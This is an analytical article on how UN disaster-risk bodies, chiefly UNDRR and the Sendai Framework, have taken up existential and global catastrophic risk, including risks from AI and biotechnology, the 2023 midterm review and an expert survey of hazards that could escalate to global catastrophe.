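# Existential risk in UN disaster-risk and security frameworks, and what changes when technology is the hazard

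## What existential risk means and how the UN divides disasters from security

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Global catastrophic risk, a broader category, is the risk of a worldwide disaster that kills a large share of the population or does damage on a similar scale. Researchers usually name nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and published one of its earliest definitions in 2002. For years afterwards, mainly academics and think tanks used it.

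Existential risk entered UN language in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report by Secretary-General António Guterres on the future of international cooperation. Guterres wrote that humanity had been able to end its own existence since the nuclear age began, and called for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face". The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which usually deals with floods, storms and earthquakes, took up part of that task.

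### Definitions and thresholds

UNDRR published working definitions two years later, in a briefing note that its staff wrote with the International Science Council and several research institutes. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023) defines existential risks as events that could directly or indirectly cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. It defines global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control even together. These events could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but recovery would remain possible.

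Read strictly, that last condition makes the two categories mutually exclusive, since an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, instead treat existential risk as the extreme subset of global catastrophic risk. UNDRR and the Science Council commissioned their review as groundwork for the 2023 note, which Sundaram and Mani also co-wrote, so the difference is probably due to loose drafting rather than disagreement. The subset reading is more practical because nobody can know at the start of a catastrophe whether the world will recover.

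Philosophers have tended to define existential risk more broadly than UNDRR does. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any outcome that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), writes of risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long term potential". Under either definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if few people died while it was being established. Such definitions require a view of what humanity's potential is, and 193 governments are unlikely to share one. UNDRR's narrower definition concerns whether people and their societies survive. Sundaram and Mani describe none of the current definitions as settled, only a common-sense understanding of the scale involved.

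Stauffer and colleagues call the 10% figure arbitrary and explain that researchers use it as shorthand for the size of event they have in mind. Some researchers prefer a threshold of at least 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply within years or decades, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already lived through. The US Congress използed no number in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which refers to consequences severe enough to destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm human civilization. Critics of the usual definition point out that it sets no time frame, so the same death toll would count whether it occurred over one year or a century. They add that a death toll leaves out damage to societies and ecosystems that may make a later catastrophe more likely.

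The 2023 note compares the threshold with COVID-19. It puts the pandemic's toll at 6–20 million deaths, or about 0.1% of humanity, and concludes that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. These figures are not quite consistent. In a world of about 8 billion people, 6–20 million deaths are 0.075–0.25% of the population. The 10% threshold is 800 million deaths, which is about 130 times the low estimate but only 40 times the high one, so the factor of 100 holds only if COVID-19 killed 8 million people or fewer. The 25% threshold is 2 billion deaths, which is 100 to about 330 times the pandemic's toll. The 10% threshold may therefore be closer to the scale of COVID-19 than the note suggests, though it is still far larger.

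### How disaster officials build up a risk: a flood

All these definitions describe an end state, whereas disaster officials start with the conditions that exist before anything happens. Their standard vocabulary comes from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people and assets in the area the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. Capacity is the strengths and resources a community can use to cope. Disaster risk is the potential loss over a given period, which analysts work out as a probability from all four factors.

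A river flood shows how the parts combine. The hazard is the river topping its banks. The exposure is the town on the flood plain, and its vulnerability lies in things like weak walls, single-storey houses and residents who cannot walk far. Pumps, boats and a practised evacuation plan are capacity. Suppose that 10,000 people live on the plain, that a severe flood comes once in 100 years on average, and that it would kill one resident in 100. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

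0.01 floods a year × 10,000 people × 0.01 deaths per person = 1 death a year

In practice that means no deaths in most years and 100 in the year of the flood. (The UN text names the factors but doesn't give a formula, and multiplying them is a common simplification.) If the town moves half its residents to higher ground, the expected loss halves. If instead a warning system and stronger houses cut the death rate to one in 1,000, the expected loss falls to a tenth. An embankment that keeps out half of such floods lowers the first number. Nobody can stop the rain, so most of the effort goes into where people live, how they build and how early they are warned. This kind of policy is called disaster risk reduction, and it aims to prevent new risk, reduce existing risk and manage whatever remains.

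Stauffer and colleagues apply the same method to global catastrophes. They argue that definitions centred on outcomes give governments little information about how an ordinary hazard grows into a worldwide one, and that this happens only when the hazard meets matching exposures and vulnerabilities. In a nuclear war, for example, smoke could block sunlight and cut harvests far from any target, so the death toll would depend on the food system as well as the weapons.

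The UN defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale", which is broad enough to include an existential catastrophe. But its largest category, the large-scale disaster, is one that affects a society and requires national or international assistance. That definition assumes an unharmed outside world that can send help, which might not exist in a global catastrophe. The 2023 note lists this kind of definition among the gaps in present risk governance.

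### The Sendai Framework

The main international agreement on disaster risk reduction is the Sendai Framework, which governments adopted in March 2015 at a UN conference in Sendai, Japan. The General Assembly endorsed it that June. It runs to 2030 and seeks a substantial reduction in disaster losses, from lives and health to economic and cultural assets. It sets four priorities:

1. understanding disaster risk;
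2. strengthening the institutions that govern it;
3. investing in risk reduction for the sake of resilience;
4. improving preparedness, so that communities respond effectively and "build back better" afterwards.

Land Portal's *The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction as a Tool for Conflict Prevention* describes the framework as "non-legally binding", so a government that ignores it breaks no law. Its influence comes from governments' public commitment to it and their regular reporting against seven global targets.

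Paragraph 15 applies the framework to disasters of any size, frequency or speed of onset, whether caused by natural or man-made hazards, and to related environmental, technological and biological hazards. Under the UN General Assembly's terminology, technological hazards arise from technological or industrial conditions, dangerous procedures, infrastructure failures or specific human activities. The examples include dam failures, factory explosions, chemical spills, toxic waste and nuclear radiation. None involves software, but the definition is broad enough to cover an AI system that fails while controlling a power grid, and nothing in paragraph 15 excludes such a failure.

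UN work on disaster risk reduction enjoyed broad agreement for years. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Disaster risk reduction*, passed without a vote. On 15 December 2025, the next year's resolution passed with 181 votes in favour and one against, from the United States. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, all 41 resolutions from the Assembly's economic committee went to a recorded vote that day, and the United States opposed many of them. Its vote on this one probably reflects its general stance at the UN more than any objection to disaster policy.

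### Where disasters end and security begins

Paragraph 15 covers man-made hazards, but war falls under other rules. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto. It can determine that a situation threatens the peace and impose measures that every member state must carry out. Disarmament treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons also bind the states that join them. UNDRR has no such powers and instead advises and supports governments. The General Assembly can pass resolutions on disasters, but these only recommend action.

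The 2016 terminology report draws this line in its note on hazards. The note defines anthropogenic hazards as those caused entirely or mainly by human activities and choices, but excludes "the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts" and "other situations of social instability or tension" that fall under international humanitarian law (the law of war) and national legislation. The reason is that other law already governs these situations. Experts nominated by governments negotiated the wording, and the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed their recommendations on 2 February 2017, so the line has the approval of states.

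They had done the same two years earlier in Sendai. According to PreventionWeb, UNDRR's information site, member states agreed by consensus to leave explicit references to conflict out of the framework, and Land Portal adds that negotiators deleted such references from the final text. *The peace imperative for the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* analysed the document and found no mention of the word "peace" either. It concludes that the framework avoids the social and political dynamics that help to produce disasters.

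Not everyone accepts that the line is so firm. *Disaster risk reduction during armed conflicts*, by the British charity the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), states that the UN formally recognised armed conflict as a hazard in 2021. The claim most likely refers to the hazard list by UNDRR and the International Science Council, which included international armed conflict. Its successor, in the two bodies' *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), still has a cluster named "Conflict". But the update quotes the Assembly's one-sentence definition of a hazard as its guide and leaves out the note that follows it. A technical list does not overturn wording that the Assembly has endorsed, so the UN now uses "hazard" in two ways.

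A more substantive argument against a strict division is that disasters and wars share causes. PreventionWeb lists poverty, poor governance, land use, human rights violations and drought among them. SSRC (2020), a paper from the Social Science Research Council in New York, argues similarly that the framework's planning and preparedness can lower climate-related risks that also contribute to conflict. This argument may well be right about droughts and land disputes, but it is less helpful for a weapon or a powerful machine, where the risk depends on who controls it and what they intend.

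This division has applied to nuclear technology for decades. Radiation from a damaged reactor is on the General Assembly's list of technological hazards, while a nuclear strike is a matter for the Security Council. The two are rarely confused, because reactors and warheads are different objects, usually controlled by different people. Engineered pathogens are harder to classify, since the same laboratory strain can escape through a faulty seal or be stolen. AI is harder still, because a model that helps run a hospital or an electricity network can fail by accident, and an attacker can also use the same model against the network.

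Stauffer and colleagues count both misuse and accidents as AI hazards. They expect that AI may tempt states and other groups to use autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare. They also warn that AI-driven decisions may inadvertently escalate tensions between states. In that last case, a single event could be both a disaster and a security problem, because it could start as a technical failure and end as an armed conflict.

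The limits of the exclusion are also unclear. It names armed conflict and social instability but not crime or malice as such. On a plain reading, a criminal who uses AI in peacetime to shut down a country's hospitals has created a man-made hazard within the scope of disaster policy. If an enemy state does the same thing in wartime, the event falls under the law of war and the Security Council. In the first hours, investigators may not know which of these has happened, or whether there was an attack at all. The hospitals need the same help either way, but disaster officials want information to circulate widely, whereas security officials often want to keep it secret. Even the UN General Assembly terminology refers only to sharing "non-sensitive" disaster data.

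### Five levels of adoption

These risks pass between UN institutions with very different powers, so the phrase "the UN has recognised" can mean very little or a great deal. We therefore distinguish five levels of adoption.

| Level of adoption | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside study | Researchers have made a proposal, and no UN body or state has committed itself | The review by Sundaram and Mani |
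| Secretariat report | A UN office or the Secretary-General has published the idea | The definitions of Stauffer and colleagues |
| Text adopted by states | Governments have agreed on the wording, by consensus or by vote | The Sendai Framework and the 2017 terminology |
| Standing procedure | Named bodies act at a set time or on a set signal, without fresh negotiation | Regular reporting on the Sendai targets |
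| Binding duty | International law obliges states to act or to refrain | Disarmament treaties and binding Security Council decisions |

Some documents are hard to classify. UNDRR commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani, but the two Cambridge researchers wrote it under their own names, so it counts as an outside study. The 2023 note had mostly outside authors, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, paid for its literature review and survey. It still counts as a secretariat report because UNDRR published it and a UNDRR staff member co-wrote it. Neither document commits any government. The levels also need not come in order, since a treaty can bind states to a duty without giving anyone the job of checking whether they fulfil it.

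Disaster policy may soon reach the fifth level. According to the UN summary of the session, the General Assembly decided in December 2025 to convene a conference in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to conclude a legally binding instrument on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. The Sendai Framework would stay voluntary, but states that joined the new treaty would, for the first time, have duties to one another under a global agreement on disasters in general.

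## The 2023 study on existential risk and the midterm review of the Sendai Framework

In 2022 and early 2023, governments and UN bodies carried out a midterm review of the Sendai Framework. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, used the review to argue that disaster policy should cover existential risk from new technologies. UNDRR asked the institute for a study on the subject, and some of the study's themes appeared in the review's main report, but little of this appeared in the summary sent to the General Assembly.

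### How the Simon Institute came to write the study

The Simon Institute had an opportunity to raise technological risks in May 2022 at the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction in Bali, the UN's main meeting on disaster risk. More than 5,000 people from 185 countries attended, according to the co-chairs' summary, UNDRR's *Bali Agenda for Resilience* (2022). Maxime Stauffer, the institute's co-chief executive and later the first author of the 2023 note on escalating hazards, made two statements there on risks from emerging technologies. A few months later, the institute says, it delivered the study that UNDRR had requested, which it calls the first thematic study of existential risk and rapid technological change.

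Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian researcher at the University of Cambridge, also raised existential risk in Bali, speaking for the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In her *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER* (2022), she described existential risks as those that could make the whole of humanity collapse, and acknowledged that people in the global south have other problems right now. Her session, "Beyond natural hazards", dealt with how to put the framework's wider scope into practice, so the organisers were already considering more than natural hazards when the two institutes arrived.

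### The argument of the study

UNDRR's 61-page *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) argues that the worst case at a global scale is "increasingly likely and driven by technological development". The risks of new technologies were often small next to their benefits, but the study holds that this is no longer true. It adds that technology now changes so fast that risk governance struggles to keep up. It also places both existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Sendai Framework. If that is right, disaster officials need no new mandate to work on either.

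Paragraph 15 of the framework names technological hazards but not existential risk, so the claim about existential risk depends on the paragraph setting no upper limit on size. This seems a fair reading, but a scope clause only allows governments to plan for a hazard under the framework and does not require them to.

COVID-19 showed that such a clause may achieve little. Paragraph 15 also covers biological hazards, and governments had adopted it less than five years before the pandemic began. By March 2022, 155 countries were using the online system for reporting on the framework, but the United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) contains COVID-19 deaths from only 37 of them. These countries reported about 837,000 deaths for 2020 and 2021, less than a sixth of the 5.4 million that the World Health Organization estimated worldwide.

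The flood arithmetic from the previous section gives one reason to include rare catastrophes anyway. Countries reported an average of 42,833 disaster deaths a year in 2015–2021, a figure that must leave out COVID-19, because the pandemic deaths alone would have pushed the average above it. A catastrophe at the 10% threshold, with about 800 million deaths, would kill as many people as roughly 18,700 years of disasters at that rate. If the chance of such a catastrophe were one in 18,700 a year, its expected death toll would equal that of all the reported disasters together:

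1/18,700 catastrophes a year × 800 million deaths = about 42,800 deaths a year

A disaster office could justify some work on a risk of that size, but nobody can measure the probability. A town can check its flood estimate against past floods, but there is no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened. The arithmetic shows that a very small probability would be enough to matter, but the real one could be even smaller.

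The institute concentrates on AI and biotechnology because it sees them as "major drivers of accelerating change". This focus on speed probably explains why nuclear weapons are not a main subject of the study. They could kill far more people than any AI system has so far, but they are an old technology with its own treaties. Sundaram and Mani cite later work by the Cambridge researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that partly supports the institute's choice. He considers the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather to be low. He is less certain about climate change, biological agents, nuclear war, AI and unknown future technologies, and thinks that these warrant prevention. The support is only partial because this second group also includes hazards that change more slowly than AI and biotechnology.

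### Accidents, misuse and unintended effects

According to the study's abstract, new technologies "usually have unintended effects, often cause harm accidentally, and are sometimes misused". Each of these problems calls for a different policy. A technology can have unintended effects even when it works as its makers planned. For example, an AI system that speeds up trading may also make markets less stable. Governments can look for such effects before a technology spreads and monitor them afterwards. Accidents, such as the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, call for safety standards, inspections and emergency plans, which disaster and industrial-safety agencies already know well. Misuse involves someone who intends harm and may change tactics to get around a safeguard.

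Deliberate misuse may be the rarest of the three and still produce the worst outcome, because an attacker can choose the place and time that do the most damage. It is also the hardest to fit into the Sendai Framework, which excludes armed conflict and so leaves out a state's use of an engineered pathogen in war. The study's claim about scope is therefore strongest for harms that involve no attacker.

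### What the institute wanted disaster officials to do

The study sets out 30 strategies for governing advances in AI and biotechnology. Stauffer presented a separate set of five propositions in May 2023, when governments met to discuss the midterm review.

His first proposition was that the UN should pay more attention to technological risks. These risks often originate in a few places, mostly in the global north, but people everywhere may suffer the consequences. In the flood example, by contrast, the town that builds the embankment protects itself. A small island state cannot make a laboratory or an AI company on another continent safer, so it has little control over the spending that would protect it.

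Stauffer then asked for better coordination under the existing framework. His institute had analysed the text of all the national reports submitted to the midterm review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. This is the most useful evidence in the episode because it shows how disaster agencies read paragraph 15. A text search can miss a risk that a report describes in other words, but that is unlikely to account for so few mentions. Stauffer concluded that governments needed to carry out the existing framework rather than negotiate a new one.

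In the third proposition, Stauffer argued that disaster response is expensive but generally works, whereas the severity of technological risks makes prevention more important. He added that democracies, autocracies and international organisations change their budgets only after a disaster. The review's aid figures are consistent with this, since donors spent only about 4% of disaster-related aid on prevention and preparedness in 2018 and 2019, or $0.50 of every $100 of development aid. If governments neglect prevention even for floods, which return regularly, they are unlikely to pay much for it where no disaster has yet occurred.

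Stauffer also wanted companies involved, because most technological risk comes from private activity. He named the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments, as a model, and also suggested using the International Organization for Standardization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The standards organisation publishes technical rules that are usually voluntary, while the atomic agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with states. Stauffer did not say which arrangement would suit AI. Disaster agencies would bring little leverage of their own over companies, since governments told the review that they had made minimal progress in engaging the private sector even on ordinary disasters.

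Stauffer's last proposition, which he called the most important, was that countries outside the global north must take part. Small island states need access to new technology and are extremely exposed to its risks. He pointed to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology then in preparation, as one place where they could press for both access and safety.

The five propositions are not fully consistent. Stauffer told the meeting that progress required only political will, not new processes or foresight. Yet when discussing prevention, he called for transformed institutions and "fundamentally new ideas on how we govern risk". The second position seems closer to the truth, because if governments pay for prevention only after disasters, reminding them that their mandate already covers technology will not change much.

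### What happened to the wording

UNDRR published the main report of the midterm review in March 2023. The Simon Institute says the report cites the study several times and mentions existential risks, risks from advanced AI and "dual-use applications in synthetic biology", meaning biological engineering that can be used for both medicine and weapons. The institute has an interest in showing that its work had an effect, but readers can check these claims against the report. UNDRR's *The Report of the Midterm Review* describes the document more broadly, as a summary of lessons and recommendations from states and other participants.

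The General Assembly received a 20-page summary of the findings dated 31 January 2023, some weeks before the main report. One sentence in it is close to the study's concerns: "The complexity of global catastrophic risk is overwhelming conventional governance systems". The rest of that sentence is about environmental and social change and the irreversible effects of breaching planetary boundaries, the limits to how far people can safely alter the Earth's natural systems. The summary also refers to "the existential threat of climate change". It thus kept the vocabulary of extreme risk but applied it to the environment, where disaster officials already worked.

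AI appears in the recommendations only as a tool, not as a source of danger, and synthetic biology does not appear at all. The UN suggests that advances in AI and computing power make it a priority for governments to share risk data between agencies and across borders. It also recommends that governments make better use of emerging technologies when they assess complex risks. The nearest thing to a digital hazard in the summary is cybersecurity, listed with a citation to a US submission as an example of a new risk that legislation has begun to address.

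Several recommendations could still help in a technological catastrophe. The UN asks governments to decide who is responsible for complex risks, have agencies agree on operating procedures in advance, and strengthen regional and global risk governance. It also acknowledges that knowledge of man-made hazards has improved less than knowledge of natural ones. A government could cite all of this to justify planning for an AI failure, but the recommendations don't include such planning.

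The subject came up again when delegates met to discuss the review on 17–19 May 2023. Duncan Cass-Beggs, former head of strategic foresight at the OECD, told them that no part of government or the UN was clearly responsible for AI risk. He said the departments most involved with AI usually try to promote it, so disaster officials should speak up about its dangers, though he did not expect them to control it. He said regulation would have to begin in the United States and then spread, and other countries might need to form a coalition to put pressure on the leading AI powers.

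India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, was more doubtful. He agreed that AI carried risks but asked, "do we want to create a fear that it can destroy the whole world", or encourage the technology? He compared AI with nuclear energy and the internet, which had also divided opinion. His doubts concern the study's claim that risks are no longer small next to benefits, which is the step in its argument that needs the most evidence. The nuclear comparison only partly supports his position, because governments accepted nuclear energy but also created an international agency to inspect it. That agency is one of the two bodies that Stauffer proposed to use.

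According to the Simon Institute, the official summary of the meeting records that panellists encouraged disaster officials to apply strategic foresight and "to incorporate and advocate for technological risk management approaches". That sentence does not mention AI, biotechnology or existential risk, and "technological risk" could mean a chemical spill as easily as a runaway AI system. It reports panellists' advice and does not commit any government to follow it.

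Delegates at the same meeting adopted a political declaration, which carries more authority because states agreed to it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023) reports that delegates called for better governance, investment in resilience and a focus on preventing disasters. The Simon Institute's account of its own influence quotes the panel summary and lists what the midterm report adopted from its work, but doesn't claim any influence on the declaration. This is weak evidence that the declaration doesn't refer to existential risk, since an organisation that wanted to show results would probably have mentioned such a reference.

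The Secretary-General reported on the follow-up a year later, in the United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024). The report covers progress on the framework's goal, targets and priorities, and on the midterm review's calls to action. One section covers the plan to protect everyone on Earth with early warning systems. This is a sensible priority for storms and floods, since about one person in three still lacked adequate coverage in 2022, but it is less clear what an early warning system would monitor in an AI company or a laboratory.

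Stauffer's argument that governments need only carry out what they have already agreed will no longer apply once the framework expires in 2030. If governments negotiate a successor, they will have to decide whether to keep the broad wording of paragraph 15, narrow it or name hazards such as AI. Keeping it would be easiest, but almost no national reports mentioned technological risk under that wording, and there is little reason to expect that future reports would if it stayed the same.

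### Did a few institutes supply the idea?

A small group of organisations produced much of this material. The Simon Institute spoke in Bali, wrote the study, sat on the panel in May 2023 and helped to write the note on escalating hazards. CSER also spoke in Bali and worked on the note. This was not improper, but UNDRR had asked an organisation that exists to reduce global catastrophic risks whether such risks belonged in disaster policy, so the answer was fairly predictable.

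Research in this field is also concentrated in a few countries. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language academic literature up to 2024 and found that US and UK authors accounted for 64.8% of it, authors in other European countries for 38.8%, in southern and south-east Asia for 3.6%, in South America for 3.4% and in Africa for 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because many papers have authors in several countries. A search in other languages might have found more work from elsewhere. Sundaram and Mani also found no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks.

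In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a broader version of the worry. They welcome research on human extinction but note that philanthropists have given the field's institutions hundreds of millions of dollars and that its ideas have entered reports by the UN Secretary-General. They want the field held to high standards because it attracts scholars who hope to change the course of society and its work could affect many lives. They also think its dominant ideas don't represent what most people value. If they are right, a few donors and researchers may influence which dangers the UN discusses without any government having asked them to.

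UNDRR can reasonably point out that Guterres had already called for work on existential risks in 2021, and that it had used similar language before the study. Its 2022 Global Assessment Report warned that current choices were "pushing the planet towards existential and ecosystem limits", as the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported. On its page for the later note on escalating hazards, UNDRR explains that it was responding to "growing demand" from the international community to understand large-scale risks. The study was also one of many contributions to the review. Seventy-five member states held national consultations, and 25 parts of the UN system and 26 groups of other participants sent in contributions.

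The reference to growing demand is the least convincing part of this reply. National disaster agencies hardly mentioned technological risk in their reports, so they evidently were not asking for work on it. The demand more likely came from the Secretary-General's office and from researchers who already worked on the subject. Governments could reject the idea, and Mishra's answer shows that one was willing to question it in public. But much of the wording had disappeared before it reached the General Assembly, so we can infer little from its disappearance about what governments think of the idea.

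The worry therefore seems justified about who set the agenda, but less so about the result, since the institutes gained a hearing and no commitments. UNDRR could have addressed much of this worry at modest cost with a second study, by researchers from a region where few people write about these risks. They might have chosen different hazards, or asked more directly what a country with weak flood defences should give up to prepare for an AI catastrophe.

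The thematic study counts as an outside study on the levels of adoption because, although UNDRR commissioned and published it, the institute wrote it as a contribution to the review. With the midterm report, the idea that disaster policy should cover existential risk from technology reached the level of a secretariat report. States have approved the term "technological hazards" since 2015, but there is no sign that they adopted the broader idea in the midterm review. No standing procedure or binding duty resulted either.

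## The expert survey of hazards that could escalate to global catastrophe

The thematic study for the midterm review concentrated on AI and biotechnology from the start, while a second project asked disaster experts which hazards on the UN's list could grow into a global catastrophe. UNDRR, the International Science Council, the Simon Institute and CSER published the results on 14 September 2023 in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the briefing note that also contains UNDRR's working definitions. In it, Stauffer and colleagues name ten hazards with escalation potential, meaning that each could cause a global or existential catastrophe if it combined with matching exposures and vulnerabilities. They add AI and climate change, which the UN list lacked.

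### How the survey worked

The authors started from the Hazard Information Profiles, the standard list that UNDRR and the Science Council maintain. At the time, the list had 302 entries of eight types: 88 biological, 60 meteorological and hydrological, 53 technological, 35 geological, 25 chemical, 24 environmental, 9 extraterrestrial and 8 societal. National agencies routinely handle many of these, such as pesticides and invasive species. The authors surveyed expert groups linked to UNDRR to learn which hazards might escalate to a global scale and by what mechanism.

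They also reviewed publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and held two online consultations, one before the survey on 9 September 2022 and one after it on 17 March 2023. Participants suggested further literature, helped refine the survey and commented on its results.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance paid for the literature review and the survey and employed two of the seven authors. It had an interest in the outcome because it was campaigning to bring new technologies into disaster policy. But the results don't look tailored to that interest. The list that respondents judged contained no AI hazards, and their top ten included toxic algae and environmental damage from war.

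Stauffer and colleagues used 254 responses. No sector supplied more than 31% of them and no world region more than 28%, a wider spread than in the academic literature on these risks. Only 1% came from the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers don't report how many experts they invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate or tell how the people who answered differ from those who did not.

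### What the votes can support

The authors measured agreement on each hazard as the share of respondents who thought it had escalation potential, out of all who answered yes or no. They dropped every hazard with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the highest agreement. All 26 people who answered yes or no for international armed conflict said yes (100%), compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods (49%).

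The label "10 most reported hazards" in the note is misleading, because the hazards are ranked by agreement and more people said yes to flash floods than to armed conflict. Agreement is still a better measure than a raw count, which mostly reflects how many respondents know a subject. But agreement ignores how many people answered, which matters a great deal when the minimum is five responses.

The note gives no margins of error, but its counts are enough to estimate some. The figures that follow are our own arithmetic and use the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating the range in which a true share probably lies. When all *n* people in a sample say yes, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

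*n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

The constant, 3.84, is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For armed conflict, the lower end of the interval is 26 ÷ 29.84, so true agreement is probably above about 87%. A hazard with five yes answers and no dissent would also score 100% and tie for first place, but the lower end of its interval is 5 ÷ 8.84, or about 57%. The interval for flash floods runs from about 38% to 60%. A hazard at the top of the ranking could therefore have little more real support than one that divided its judges evenly.

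Chance also affects small samples more. Suppose that 70% of all experts believe a hazard could escalate. Five of them picked at random would all say yes about 17% of the time, whereas 26 would do so about once in 10,000 tries. If many of the 302 hazards had only five or six judges, several could have reached the top by chance. Ranking hazards by the lower end of the interval would have reduced this problem. A hazard with 20 yes answers out of 22 would then score 72% and rank above one with five out of five. The survey reports vote counts only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers cannot redo the ranking.

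The analysis above assumes a random sample of experts, but the respondents chose whether to take part and seem to have judged only some of the hazards. About 10% of them assessed armed conflict and 30% assessed flash floods. They probably answered about the hazards they work on, which adds detail but makes the hazards harder to compare, because a different group then judged each one. Specialists know their own hazard best, but they may also be the most inclined to think it important.

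A yes also reveals little about how likely a respondent thought escalation was. The survey asked which hazards may have the potential to escalate, so someone who saw a one-in-a-billion chance could give the same answer as someone who saw one in a hundred. Such a survey can produce a list of candidates, and a unanimous verdict from 26 people is worth taking seriously, but it can't show what share of all experts agree or which of two hazards is more dangerous.

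### The ten hazards

The authors list the ten hazards in no order of importance. The last column below gives the main figure for each hazard's scale from their description, if there is one.

| Hazard | How it could cause wider harm | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles reflect sunlight, cool the planet and cut harvests | Food losses for 1–2.9 billion people |
| Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered pathogen overwhelms health systems | None |
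| Antimicrobial resistance | Treatments stop working, so outbreaks are harder to contain | 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019 |
| Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and lack of oxygen kill fish and contaminate seafood | None |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke blocks sunlight and causes famine | Up to 5 billion deaths |
| Radiation agents | Fallout or a reactor accident contaminates land for long periods | Thousands of square kilometres |
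| Infrastructure disruption | Failures spread between communication, power and fuel networks | None |
| Internet of things | Attacks or solar storms disable connected devices in essential services | None |
| International armed conflict | War draws in more states and may lead to a nuclear exchange | None |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Pollution and damaged land prolong instability | None |

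Of these figures, only the estimate for nuclear winter clearly exceeds the 10% threshold of about 800 million deaths, and few of the others approach it. At the 2019 rate, antimicrobial resistance would take about 160 years to kill that many people. Stauffer and colleagues expect the internet of things to produce "significant cybersecurity crises", which is a much smaller claim than that it could cause a global catastrophe.

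The volcanic figures are more serious but easy to misread. They put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, which is the probability of the hazard, not of a catastrophe. At this rate, the past 5,000 years would have seen eight or nine such eruptions, yet the only events that Sundaram and Mani list as having reached the threshold are the Black Death and, far earlier, a disputed population collapse after the Toba eruption. Today's food trade may make us more vulnerable than our ancestors were, or better able to move grain to where it is needed. The survey's percentages don't show which, but the note's method of looking at exposure and vulnerability is useful for this kind of question.

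Harmful algal blooms are the oddest entry. They can ruin fisheries, poison people who eat shellfish and create dead zones in the sea, but the authors don't explain how this could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. They support their warning of "a major environmental crisis" by noting that blooms are becoming more frequent, severe and widespread.

The global trend in harmful algal blooms is uncertain. In *Perceived Global Increase in Algal Blooms is Attributable to Intensified Monitoring* (2021), Hallegraeff, Anderson and colleagues found no uniform global trend in harmful events after adjusting for differences in monitoring. As fish farming grew, more people monitored the water and recorded more blooms. *Coastal phytoplankton blooms expand and intensify in the 21st century* found an increase, but it covers coastal blooms in general, many of which are harmless or feed fisheries. Both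 findings could be right, because more algae need not mean more harmful events.

The scoring is the most likely reason algal blooms made the list. A few marine specialists who all said yes would have been enough to include them. These specialists may also have taken "escalation" to mean growth into a larger version of the same problem, which is a reasonable concern about algae. Neither explanation can be checked without the vote count.

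Asteroids, by contrast, are missing from the ten hazards, although the UN list includes near-Earth objects and the note mentions an asteroid impact as a possible direct cause of human extinction. This may be because fewer than five people answered, or because they disagreed. The note describes its results as aligned with the literature on global catastrophic risk, but they align only partly. According to *What could go wrong?*, a survey of such lists, Sepasspour examined 31 books and 7 reports in 2023 and found that they most often mention eight risks: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. The ten hazards cover nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanoes, and include biotechnology under engineered pandemics. They omit near-Earth objects and ecological collapse, and add algae and connected devices.

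### Why respondents missed AI and climate change

Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were absent from the UN list. Stauffer and colleagues suggest they were probably left out because each covers many hazards, some of which are still emerging. AI could contribute to engineered pathogens, surveillance or economic crashes, which belong to different types on the list. Climate change contributes to heatwaves, disease, failed harvests and migration. Respondents disagreed widely about individual environmental hazards. The researchers think this may be why respondents wanted climate change on the list, since it makes most of those hazards worse at once.

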